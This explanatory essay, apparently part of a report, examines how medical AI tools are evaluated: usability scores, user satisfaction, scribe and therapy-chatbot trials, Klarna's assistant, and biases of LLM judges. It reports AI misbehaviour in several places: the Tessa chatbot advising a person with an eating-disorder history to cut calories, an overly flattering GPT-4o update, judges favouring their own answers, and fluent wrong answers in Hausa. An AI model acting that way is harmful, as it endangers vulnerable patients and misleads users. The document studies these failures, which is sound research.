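ISO treats avoidance of harm as an outcome separate from usability, but *Usability and User Experience Design and Evaluation* (2021) describes a 2010 taxonomy that makes safety one of six main factors within usability. The hospital has to measure harm under either scheme.

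Chang, Peng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 96 studies of language models in health communication, published from 2023 to 2025, in *Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions of Large Language Models*. Eighty studies assessed the content of the model's output, most often its accuracy (48 studies) or readability (33). Twenty-nine assessed users' experience, through measures such as satisfaction and likability. Twenty-seven assessed clinical utility, which included clinicians' willingness to use a tool, their communication skills and how many AI drafts they used. The review doesn't count patient outcomes separately, and only five studies were randomised trials. Chang and colleagues excluded studies that only tested a model's accuracy on medical questions, so the share of studies that involve users is probably lower in medical research on language models as a whole.

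The 48 studies of accuracy don't measure effectiveness, which depends on what users achieve and only partly on whether an answer is accurate. In an Oxford trial, members of the public judged medical scenarios no better with a chatbot than without one, although the same models did well when tested alone. Researchers who do study users mostly collect their opinions. Chang and colleagues conclude that most of the studies rely on subjective measures, few of which have been validated.

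### The System Usability Scale

The best-known questionnaire for usability is the System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke published in 1996 and described as "quick and dirty". Users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable to the system and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable, so the scoring rule reverses the even ones:

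SUS = 2.5 × [(sum of odd answers − 5) + (25 − sum of even answers)]

The result ranges from 0 to 100. The table shortens the statements and adds one nurse's imagined answers about the drafting tool. The full wording of the statements appears on pages such as the *System Usability Scale (SUS) Score Calculator*.

| Statement | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Would like to use it often | 4 | 3 |
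| 2. Needlessly complex | 2 | 3 |
| 3. Easy to use | 5 | 4 |
| 4. Would need technical support | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Functions well integrated | 4 | 3 |
| 6. Too inconsistent | 2 | 3 |
| 7. Most people would learn it fast | 5 | 4 |
| 8. Cumbersome | 2 | 3 |
| 9. Felt confident using it | 5 | 4 |
| 10. Had to learn a lot first | 1 | 4 |

The points add up to 35, which gives a score of 87.5. This score is high only in comparison with other systems, which average about 68, and it is not a percentage.

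None of the ten statements is about whether the system's output was correct. The nurse could give the same answers if the tool had told a patient with arthritis to take methotrexate every day. Statement 9 comes closest, but it measures her confidence, and authoritative wording can raise people's confidence in a false answer. A tool that makes the same mistake every time also scores well on statement 6.

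This was a reasonable design for the software of the time. Someone who uses a word processor can see whether the letter came out as intended, so a researcher mainly needs to know how much trouble it was to produce. HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025) notes that Brooke's paper reported no test of the scale's reliability or validity. Bangor, Kortum and Miller later analysed more than 2,300 questionnaires and found that the ten answers were highly consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha of 0.91). The SUS is therefore a dependable measure of how easy people find a system to use, but not of anything more.

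Elhilali, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Based Patient Simulation to Foster Communication Skills*, used the scale to rate a chatbot that plays a patient so that medical students can practise taking a medical history. Five students gave it 82.5, 82.5, 95, 97.5 and 100, an average of 91.5. With so few students, the 95% confidence interval ran from 81.1 to 101.9, and its upper end is above the highest possible score.

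The students' comments were more informative than the average score. They found the tool simple and pleasant but missed having feedback on how they had done. One who was about to graduate rated it "rather not" helpful for their studies, because practice in taking histories was not enough. Elhilali and colleagues accept that good usability alone does not make a teaching tool effective. They did not measure whether students took better histories after using it, which a medical school would most want to know.

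### Whether satisfied users are effective users

A satisfaction score could still stand in for effectiveness if the two were correlated. Researchers in human-computer interaction tested this long before language models were widely used.

In *Measuring usability*, Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk (2000) had 87 people solve 20 problems by searching for information about programming. The time people took had a negligible correlation with the quality of their solutions. The researchers also reviewed 19 recent experiments on complex tasks and found that 11 had measured only one or two of the three parts of usability. When those experimenters made claims about overall usability, they assumed that the unmeasured parts would agree with the measured ones.

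*Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (Hornbæk and Law, 2007) tested that assumption on a larger scale. Hornbæk and Law requested the raw data behind 386 papers and obtained usable data from 73 studies.

| Pair of measures | Average correlation | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness and efficiency | 0.247 | ± 0.059 |
| Efficiency and satisfaction | 0.196 | ± 0.064 |
| Effectiveness and satisfaction | 0.164 | ± 0.062 |

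A correlation of 0.164 means satisfaction accounts for less than 3% of the variance in effectiveness. If both measures follow a bell curve, the more satisfied of two randomly chosen users is also the more effective about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

However, Hornbæk and Law also describe an earlier analysis by Nielsen and Levy, in which users preferred the interface they performed best with in about three quarters of 57 studies. The two results are compatible because Hornbæk and Law correlated individual people's scores wherever they could, while Nielsen and Levy compared each interface's average scores, and averaging removes much of the variation between people. A hospital choosing between two products is also comparing averages, so satisfaction may be a better guide for it than the correlation of 0.164 suggests, though it would still choose the worse performer about one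 time in four.

Sauro and Lewis questioned the low correlations in *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009). They analysed 90 usability tests, largely from industry, and found correlations of 0.44 to 0.60 when users rated their satisfaction straight after each task. They argued that the measures share an underlying factor of general usability. But when users gave one rating at the end of the test, as they do with the SUS, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.24, close to those of Hornbæk and Law. An evaluator who wants to use satisfaction as evidence of effectiveness should therefore ask for ratings after each reply or case, not once at the end of a pilot.

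Even the higher figures come from software whose users could mostly tell whether they had succeeded, which someone asking a chatbot about a child's fever often can't. Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, studied what satisfaction consists of in that situation. They showed 191 caregivers GPT-4o's answers to questions about children's infections (OpenAI has since superseded the model). Each caregiver rated six answers for overall satisfaction and on eight qualities.

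Before seeing any answers, the caregivers rated accuracy and credibility as the most important qualities, but in their later ratings, usefulness had the strongest link with satisfaction. Each extra point for usefulness multiplied the odds of a higher satisfaction rating by 2.53, compared with 2.15 for thoroughness and 1.48 for empathy or warmth. Since the same people gave all the ratings in the same sitting, a general liking for an answer could account for part of these links.

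In this survey, "accuracy" meant how correct an answer seemed to the caregiver. Huang and colleagues deliberately left out qualities that take medical expertise to judge, such as how harmful an answer might be. This was sensible, since caregivers could only have guessed, but it also means their satisfaction scores could not replace a safety review. Medical disclaimers lowered caregivers' confidence in low-risk situations but raised their trust in riskier ones. A developer who tuned a chatbot to please caregivers with mostly minor questions might therefore remove a warning that matters in the rare serious case.

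Readers notice and like empathy, and Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared it with accuracy in *Safety, accuracy, empathic communication, information quality, and readability*. In June 2026 they asked five chatbots 58 questions about bladder pain syndrome. Three senior urologists scored the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

| Chatbot | Median empathy (1–5) | Median accuracy (1–5) | Unsafe answers |
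|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3 of 58 |
| Copilot | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4 of 58 |
| Gemini | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4 of 58 |
| DeepSeek | 4.33 | 3.00 | 5 of 58 |
| Doubao | 3.67 | 3.00 | 5 of 58 |

DeepSeek scored highest for empathy and Doubao lowest, but they tied for the lowest accuracy score. Zhu and colleagues name ChatGPT as the most accurate, though its median accuracy score was the same as Copilot's and Gemini's. Across the five models, the correlation between median empathy and median accuracy is zero.

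Five systems are too few to estimate a correlation, and the differences in unsafe answers could easily be due to chance. Urologists rated the chatbots' empathy, and patients may perceive it differently. The same three people scored both empathy and accuracy, which usually makes the scores more similar, but DeepSeek's two scores still diverged. The chatbot rated most empathetic was one of the two least accurate.

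### Developers who felt faster

Programming is a good test of whether people can judge their own efficiency, because a researcher can time the work. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They brought 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for about five years on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

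Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI than without it (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). Before starting, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

A survey at the end of such a pilot would have recorded a large gain in productivity. The developers knew their code well and had no evident reason to overrate the tools, but they were wrong about the direction of the effect. This is perhaps because waiting for an assistant and correcting its output takes less effort than writing code, and so feels shorter. The clinicians who tried AI-drafted replies in live pilots made a similar but smaller mistake.

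The 19% slowdown in METR's original trial is not a reliable estimate for current tools. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer models and 57 developers, and published early results in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both included no effect.

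METR regarded these estimates as unreliable and decided to change the experiment's design. Some developers would not join because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the true gain may be larger than the estimates. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to record how long each task took.

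The follow-up is weak evidence that AI had begun to save experienced developers time, but it doesn't make self-reported speed a reliable measure. If developers now feel 20% faster and are 20% faster, their reports have become accurate because the tools changed, and an evaluator could find that out only by timing the work.

### AI note-taking

Hospitals buy AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from consultations, mainly to relieve clinicians of paperwork. Two randomised trials published in 2025 measured whether the scribes achieve this.

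Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, assigned 238 physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, to a competing scribe called Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. The trial lasted two months, and physicians used the scribes in roughly a third of visits. Nabla reduced the time spent on each note by 9.5% compared with usual practice, or about half a minute on a five-minute note. DAX Copilot did not reduce or increase that time significantly. Physicians with either scribe reported somewhat less burnout and mental load than those without.

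Researchers at the University of Wisconsin gave 66 clinicians an AI scribe made by Abridge, with randomly assigned start dates, and followed them for 24 weeks. Burnout scores fell by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and clinicians spent about 30 minutes less per day on documentation.

Errors in the notes received much less attention. In the UCLA trial, physicians reported occasionally seeing clinically significant inaccuracies, and the researchers recorded one mild patient safety event. These are useful warnings, but they do not establish an error rate, because physicians can report only the errors they notice, and omissions are easy to miss.

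Such reports also don't show whether AI scribes make notes worse, because physicians forget things and copy old errors forward when they write notes themselves. To compare them, independent reviewers would have to check both kinds of notes against recordings of the visits, without knowing whether a physician or a scribe wrote each one.

Trials favour time and burnout as measures partly because checking notes for dangerous errors takes so long. Suppose that one note in 500 contains a dangerous error under usual practice and that a scribe doubles the rate. Reviewers would need to check about 11,700 notes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. At ten minutes a note, this would take nearly 4,000 hours. By contrast, the computer system already records the time spent on each note, and a burnout questionnaire takes each physician a few minutes.

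A smaller audit, like the Duke researchers' check of AI notes against 40 recorded visits, can reveal a frequent weakness but cannot measure the rate of rare, dangerous mistakes.

### Mental-health chatbots

Satisfaction and outcome are harder to separate for a chatbot that offers therapy, because how users feel is part of the target property. Developers commonly report acceptability (whether people like the chatbot and would recommend it), engagement (how much they use it) and therapeutic alliance (how strongly they feel that it understands them and works with them towards shared goals). All three can be high even when a user's depression has not improved.

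Researchers at Dartmouth measured both symptoms and users' ratings in a 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot they had built on a language model and trained on therapy dialogues. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, symptom scores fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list. The anxiety and eating-disorder groups also improved more with Therabot. Participants used it for more than six hours on average and rated their alliance with it about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist.

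The symptom scores are the evidence that Therabot helped, but they are not conclusive. People on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, so some of the benefit may have come from attention and hope. A trial against another supportive app would better separate those effects from Therabot's own. The alliance ratings add little evidence because only the Therabot group could give them, so the trial cannot show whether a stronger alliance caused more improvement.

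Studies of human therapy give some idea of how well alliance works as a proxy for improvement. Flückiger and colleagues combined 295 of them in 2018 and found an average correlation of 0.28 between alliance and outcome. The link is real, but alliance accounts for only about 8% of the variance in outcomes. Improvement may also explain part of the correlation, since patients who are getting better probably think more highly of their therapist. Nobody knows whether the correlation is the same for chatbots, which can easily produce warm and attentive language.

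Engagement is harder still to interpret. Someone may stop using a therapy chatbot because it failed or because they have recovered, and heavy use may indicate benefit or dependence. In a 2025 trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, and to socialize less with other people. Participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Either way, a developer who judged success only by hours of use would have counted heavy use as a good result even though heavier users tended to be lonelier. User approval can also mislead. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was excessively flattering, although users had responded well to it in tests.

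In November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee what evidence it should require for a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression. The questions covered endpoints (the results by which a trial judges a treatment), the comparison group and the length of follow-up. At the time, the FDA had not authorised any device based on generative AI for a mental-health condition. The committee's advice does not bind the FDA, but the choice of endpoint affects what developers must show. If engagement counted, a company could qualify with an app that people enjoy, even if it did not reduce symptoms more than an active comparison did.

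Average symptoms can improve while a few people come to serious harm, so they are not enough to show readiness either. If a chatbot mishandled a suicidal crisis in one user out of 1,000, a trial with 106 users would have about a 90% chance of seeing no such case. The Therabot researchers read the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate response from the chatbot. Their results therefore support a readiness claim about a chatbot supervised by staff, and an unsupervised version would need its own trial.

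*Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* (Jeong, Cha and Suh, 2026) found eight studies of chatbots designed for extended conversations with cancer patients or their caregivers. Three of the chatbots were mainly for emotional support. Only one of the eight studies, a randomised trial of counselling based on ChatGPT, used validated measures of psychological outcomes. Another used an unvalidated scale to ask users about their state of mind, and four assessed the accuracy of the responses. None assessed whether the chatbot could keep track of a conversation.

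Three of the eight studies did not report on safety risks, and Jeong and colleagues rightly count this as missing information rather than as a sign of safety. Most of the chatbots were prototypes, and checking response quality is a sensible first step for a prototype. It becomes a problem only if a hospital adopts a chatbot on the basis of that check.

### When satisfaction is what the deployer wants

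Even an accurate system helps nobody if people cannot or will not use it. ISO gives a similar main reason to care about usability, which is that the intended users may avoid a system that is less usable than expected. The physicians at UCLA left their scribes off in about two thirds of visits, and so lost any benefit from them in those visits. Low satisfaction is therefore a good reason to look for a problem before a wider launch, and the accompanying comments often identify the problem, as the students' comments did with the simulated patient.

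Poor usability can also cause harm directly. Melnick and colleagues surveyed 870 US physicians about their electronic health records and reported in 2020 that the average SUS score was 45.9, far below the usual 68. Each additional point was associated with 3% lower odds of burnout. This does not prove that better software would reduce burnout, because exhausted physicians may judge their software more harshly. But the Wisconsin trial makes it more plausible that relief from paperwork reduces burnout.

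For a hospital losing physicians to exhaustion, burnout can itself be the target property. A questionnaire then measures it almost directly, because burnout consists largely of how people feel. The main worry is that physicians who know they have received a sought-after tool may report feeling better for a while whatever it does, which is a reason to repeat the questionnaire after the novelty wears off. With that precaution, the scribe trials are good evidence that scribes reduce burnout.

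Some people also argue that scribes make care safer, because rested physicians make fewer mistakes. Panagioti and colleagues pooled 47 studies in 2018 and found that burnout was associated with about twice the odds of a patient safety incident. If that relationship is causal, a scribe that reduces burnout could also reduce safety incidents. But physicians can also save time and effort by checking the scribe's notes less carefully, which would improve the burnout score and let more errors through. A hospital can monitor this by including a few notes with known errors in a monthly training exercise and recording how many errors the physicians catch.

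## Scalability of the system and of the test

A system is scalable if it can serve many more people at little extra cost, and a test is scalable if evaluators can run it on many more answers at little extra cost. A hospital with 100,000 messages to answer wants both, but it may not get both. A small model that is cheap to run in a rural clinic can be expensive to test if few people can judge its answers.

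### Serving many people cheaply

Companies that use chatbots for customer service usually track three measures of scale:

- *Cost per contact* is the total cost of the service divided by the number of conversations, calls or messages.
- *Latency* is how long a user waits for a reply.
- *Containment rate* is the share of contacts that never reach a human.

All three are easy to get from bills and computer logs, but none of them measures whether the user got help. Containment is the most misleading because it includes every contact that never reaches staff, whether the chatbot solved the problem or the user gave up.

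Suppose a company tries two systems on 1,000 contacts each.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Contained by the system | 700 | 800 |
| Resolved by the system | 650 | 600 |
| Contained but not resolved | 50 | 200 |
| Passed to staff | 300 | 200 |

System B has a higher containment rate than system A, 80% against 70%, but it solves fewer problems. If staff solve every problem that reaches them, 950 people have their problems solved under system A and 800 under system B.

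System B also costs less than A, but only if enough of the people it fails to help don't come back. If an automated contact costs 50 cents and each one passed to staff costs another $6, the totals before anyone comes back are $2,300 for A and $1,700 for B. If everyone with an unsolved problem comes back and reaches a member of staff, the totals rise to $2,600 for A and $2,900 for B.

### Klarna's customer-service assistant

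The best-known claims about scale come from Klarna, a Swedish payments company that launched an assistant built on OpenAI's models in early 2024. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* reprints the company's announcement after the first month. According to the announcement, the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents and finished their errands in under two minutes, compared with 11 before. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected a $40 million improvement in profit. OpenAI repeats several of the figures on its site, but this is not independent confirmation because OpenAI supplied the model.

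Most of these figures measure volume, speed or satisfaction. The 25% drop in repeat inquiries, which Klarna attributed to handling requests more accurately, comes closest to measuring whether customers were helped. It is better evidence than containment would be, because people with unsolved problems often come back. But some give up instead, and Klarna did not explain in the announcement how it counted repeat inquiries.

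In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in how the company organised the work, and that this had lowered quality. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's interview with him, reports that he wanted customers to always have the option of speaking to a human. His admission deserves some weight because he had little reason to invent a problem with his own strategy. But he did not say how much quality had fallen or which measure showed the decline.

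Klarna kept the assistant. It began its new recruitment scheme with two agents and aimed eventually to replace the few thousand it already used through outside contractors. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was still putting AI first. Observer's *Klarna's First Public Earnings Report* (2025) reports that by November 2025 Siemiatkowski was crediting the assistant with the work of more than 850 full-time employees and $60 million in savings. In the same month, Customer Experience Dive (2025) quoted an analyst at the research firm Forrester who thought Klarna had "overpivoted" to AI.

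The two positions are compatible, because an assistant can save money on routine questions while customers with difficult ones get worse service. The figures of 850 jobs and $60 million would not show whether this happened. Klarna would have to publish how many problems were solved, separately for easy and hard cases.

### The withdrawal of Tessa

The developers of Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, chose a chatbot largely because it would scale. An earlier online programme had worked better with a human moderator, but *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) says that paying moderators was not a viable way to reach a large population. Fitzsimmons-Craft told MDedge, a medical news site, that human guidance was "not the most scalable" option.

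This was a sensible argument, because fewer than 20% of people who develop an eating disorder receive treatment. Suppose a moderated programme prevents ten cases per 100 women but can reach only 1,000, while a chatbot prevents three per 100 and reaches 20,000. The chatbot would prevent 600 cases, compared with 100 for the moderated programme.

The developers also tested whether the chatbot worked. In *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), they randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to Tessa or a waiting list. After six months, concern about weight and shape had fallen further in the Tessa group, by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a small effect). The odds of remaining free of an eating disorder were about twice as high (odds ratio 2.13, 95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). Depression and anxiety did not improve more in the Tessa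 group than on the waiting list.

The version in the trial could send only replies that people had written in advance. In 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to write new replies. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) was promoting Tessa in spring 2023 as it prepared to close its long-running helpline. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that the chatbot advised Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, to lose one to two pounds a week and to eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

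NEDA and Cass disagree about who was responsible. Cass's founder said that NEDA's contract covered the change, while NEDA's chief executive said that nobody had told her organisation about it. Both agree that the chatbot had gained the ability to write new replies. The trial was therefore no longer evidence about the system NEDA was offering. The reports do not establish how often Tessa gave dieting advice or whether anyone became ill because of it. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) quotes NEDA's statement that the chatbot "may have given" harmful information.

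Prewritten replies could also be harmful. When one user told the original Tessa that she hated her appearance and had no friends, it replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* treats this reply as a sign that Tessa was never truly rule-based, since it also used an AI algorithm. That seems mistaken, because Chan and colleagues list the reply among their standard scripted ones. They used the algorithm to detect whether a user's message was positive or negative, so that Tessa could give a more suitable reply.

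### Models cheap enough to run locally

Cost also affects which model people use. A clinic with little money and an unreliable internet connection may run a small model on its own computer, while researchers test a large one in a data centre. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, tested how this could affect patients in northern Nigeria, where many people speak Hausa.

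They wrote 12 questions in English, four each on malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, with matching versions in Hausa. For each disease, one question asked for the treatment, one described an emergency, one invited the model to approve something dangerous and one asked about a traditional remedy. In one tuberculosis question, a patient felt well after two months and asked whether to stop treatment, which normally lasts six. The researchers put the questions to five small models and one frontier model, a Gemini model reached over the internet.

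Two fluent Hausa speakers independently scored 128 responses against Nigerian treatment guidelines. They gave 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a partially correct one, 0 for a wrong, missing or unintelligible one, and −1 for a harmful one. The second row of the table is calculated from the published averages.

| Models and questions | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Five small models, all diseases | 1.57 | −0.03 |
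| Five small models, tuberculosis only | 1.60 | 0.05 |
| Frontier model | 2.00 | 1.75 |

The small models were mostly competent in English but averaged near zero in Hausa, where they failed in several ways. MedGemma, which Google had adapted for medicine, ran out of time on most of the Hausa questions, and Llama 3.1 answered a substantial minority in Swahili, an unrelated language. A patient would notice these failures and look for help elsewhere. The small models also gave some fluent wrong answers, which are more dangerous.

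Gabriel and colleagues conclude that neither Hausa nor the medicine is the obstacle, because the frontier model handled both, but the evidence is thin. Six models and 24 questions should have produced 144 responses, but service errors removed some of the frontier model's. The published averages are consistent only if the raters scored eight of its answers, four in each language, all about tuberculosis. The gap between the small models and the frontier model is just as wide on tuberculosis alone, but the study has no evidence about how the frontier model would answer in Hausa on malaria or sickle cell disease.

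The rate of harm is uncertain too. The raters had no clinical qualifications, and they agreed well about correctness (a kappa of 0.70) but poorly about harm (0.22). One rater usually counted an unintelligible reply to an emergency as harmful, and the other did not. At first, 38% of the small models' Hausa answers counted as harmful, compared with 5% of their English ones. Gabriel and colleagues then adopted a rule that failing to convey urgent advice in an emergency is harmful but that unintelligible text elsewhere is not, and the Hausa figure fell to 25%. They wrote the rule after seeing the disagreement, and they acknowledge that it does not make the original ratings more reliable.

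The study includes no survey of which models Nigerian clinics use, and four of its five small models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. It is still a good reason for a clinic to test the model it can afford in the language its patients speak, even if that model has excellent English scores.

### How software scores answers

Two Hausa speakers can score 128 answers, but paying them to score 100,000 would be impractical. Evaluators who want a scalable test therefore use software to score answers, most simply with multiple-choice questions. The model receives a question with options labelled A to D, and a program finds the letter in its reply and compares it with an answer key. Some programs instead check which of the four letters the model assigns the highest probability. The score is the share of matches. Once people have written the key, scoring costs almost nothing and gives the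 same result every time.

A drawback of multiple-choice tests is that patients do not give a chatbot four options, one of them correct. In 2025 Bedi and colleagues took 68 medical exam questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". All six models they tested scored lower, by about 9 to 38 percentage points. The new format may be harder for people too, but the size of the drop suggests that several models had relied partly on recognising a familiar answer.

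An LLM judge can also score free text. Suppose the imaginary hospital wants to score a draft reply to a patient who takes methotrexate and has a fever.

1. **The prompt.** The hospital gives the judge the patient's message, the draft and instructions for scoring. It may add a reply that a physician has approved.
2. **The rubric.** The instructions include a list of criteria with points. Telling the patient to call the clinic today earns 5 points, asking about other symptoms earns 2, and saying that the fever can wait loses 5.
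3. **The score.** The judge decides whether the draft meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points. A draft that only tells the patient to call gets 5 out of 7, or 71%.
4. **Agreement with human raters.** Physicians score a sample of the same drafts, and the hospital compares their scores with the judge's.

Other judges read two answers and choose the better one. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, uses rubrics.

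The last step needs a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, such as kappa, as well as a percentage. Suppose a physician and a judge each pass 90 of 100 drafts and fail 10, but they agree on only two of the failures. They agree on 84 drafts, but they would agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is only 0.11, and the judge has missed eight of the ten drafts that the physician rejected. The Hausa raters' verdicts on harm also had high agreement (82.8%) but a low kappa (0.22).

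Judges can do much better than that. In 2025, the Wisconsin researchers who developed PDSQI-9 reported that a judge based on OpenAI's o3-mini agreed closely with physicians about summaries of patients' records (0.818, where 1 is perfect) and took 22 seconds per summary. Its agreement with the physicians, like their agreement with one another, may be lower when all the summaries are fairly good.

### Known biases of LLM judges

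Judges often prefer longer answers. In 2024 Dubois and colleagues studied AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. One model's win rate was 22.9% when they asked it to be more concise and 64.3% when they asked it to be more wordy. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to 41.9% to 51.6%. Longer answers sometimes contain more useful content, so the correction may also remove some real differences in quality.

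Style has a similar effect. Feuer and colleagues reported in 2025 that judges' preferences did not correlate with separate measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following, and that the judges weighted style more heavily than factual accuracy. A hospital that asks a judge for one overall score could therefore choose the most polished drafts. Separate scores for accuracy and style help if the judge can tell when a statement is false.

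Krumdick and colleagues found in 2025 that language models used as judges agreed with experts much less on questions the models could not answer correctly themselves. Judges did better when given a correct answer written by a person, and a weak judge with such an answer could outperform a strong judge without one. This improves the test but makes it less scalable, because someone has to write the answers.

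Some judges also favour answers from their own model. Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025) compared nine judges with human raters on more than 5,000 answers and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher scores to their own answers, and to those of related models, than quality could explain. Chen and colleagues (2025) used questions with verifiable answers, such as mathematics problems, and found that stronger models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. But when stronger models were wrong, they were also more inclined than weaker ones to prefer their own answers. Having the judge reason at length before deciding reduced this tendency.

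These results come from models that developers have since replaced, so the sizes of the biases may have changed. A hospital can easily check its own judge by adding a paragraph of empty courtesies to a draft to see whether the score rises, or by swapping the order of two answers to see whether the verdict changes. It should also avoid using a judge from the same family as the model that wrote the drafts.

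### When judges and people share a bias

Evaluators usually defend a judge by showing that it agrees with people. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 and human experts chose the same answer in 85% of comparisons in which neither declared a tie, while the experts agreed with one another in 81%. This is good evidence that a judge can replace human raters, but it is evidence of accuracy only if the raters are accurate.

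Suppose that hurried physicians and an LLM judge each pick the safer draft in 100 pairs. The longer draft is safer in 60 pairs and the shorter one in 40. If the physicians and the judge always choose the longer draft, they agree on every pair but are wrong about 40 of them. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not reveal these errors.

A model used as a judge could easily share human raters' mistakes, because developers train many models on human preferences. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment found fewer factual errors in authoritative answers, although those answers contained more of them. A judge that matched the crowdworkers exactly would repeat that mistake. Rubric writers can also pass on their assumptions. Gabriel and colleagues cite a critique of HealthBench, according to which rubrics based on physicians' opinions may reflect regional assumptions. If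 a rubric recommended a drug that Nigerian guidelines prohibit, a judge and a physician who both followed it would agree on the wrong score.

Adding more judges may not help much. In 2025 Kim and colleagues found that, on one set of benchmark results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Benchmarks that use LLM judges also tend to resemble one another, so a high score on several of them is weaker evidence than it appears. The hospital needs some cases where it knows the right answer independently of anyone's preference, such as drafts in which a pharmacist has put a wrong dose.

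### The case for scale

Experts who read a small sample carefully can miss failures that appear only when many people use a system. Tessa's developers specialised in eating disorders and wrote the chatbot's scripts themselves, but they did not foresee that a user, asked when she felt best about her body, would answer "When I was underweight and could see my bones". The chatbot praised her for recognising a moment of confidence. The team found such exchanges by reviewing conversations containing 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. This took seven reviewers at most 60 hours over six months, not counting meetings and repairs. They had made many changes by 10 March 2020, and they found only minor errors in the 26,305 lines of comments that users sent from then on.

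An LLM judge can extend this kind of search to many more drafts. Suppose one drafted reply in 5,000 is dangerous. A panel of physicians that reads 300 drafts has about a 6% chance of seeing one. Among 100,000 drafts, about 20 will be dangerous. A judge that catches 80% of dangerous drafts and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones will flag about 1,016 of them, of which 16 are dangerous. Physicians can then read the flagged drafts. If they read 1,016 drafts chosen at random instead, they would probably find no dangerous ones.

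For this to work, the judge only has to flag dangerous drafts much more often than safe ones, because physicians make the final decision about each flagged draft. But if it shares the physicians' blind spot for, say, confident mistakes about urgency, it may flag none of those, however many drafts it reads. Physicians should therefore also read a random sample of the drafts the judge passed, which would reveal a blind spot for common mistakes. Rare mistakes would require an enormous sample, so it is more practical to insert known errors of each kind and count how many the judge catches.

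## Clinical safety and benefit measured directly

In medicine the target property has three parts: whether patients avoid harm, whether patients and clinicians make correct decisions, and whether patients end up healthier. Suppose a patient who takes methotrexate develops a fever and writes to the imaginary hospital. The drug can weaken the immune system, so the correct decision is to have a clinician assess her that day. If the drafted reply tells her to rest at home, the decision is wrong, but she may still recover. She may also become seriously ill despite coming in promptly. One patient's outcome is therefore weak evidence of the quality of the advice, and researchers need many patients to find out whether better decisions lead to better health.

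### Ranking the evidence

Most studies of medical language models measure something further from the patient than this. The table starts with the most distant kind of evidence.

| Evidence | What researchers measure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Correct choices from a list | Whether the model copes without a list or a complete history |
| Rubric-scored conversations | Desirable and undesirable content in a reply | Whether the rubric covers what matters for this patient |
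| Expert-rated advice | Harm that physicians would expect if someone followed the advice | Whether anyone would follow it |
| Trials with users | Decisions people make with and without the model | Whether the decisions change anyone's health |
| Patient outcomes | Recovery, illness, injury and death | How much of any difference the model caused, unless there is a good control group |

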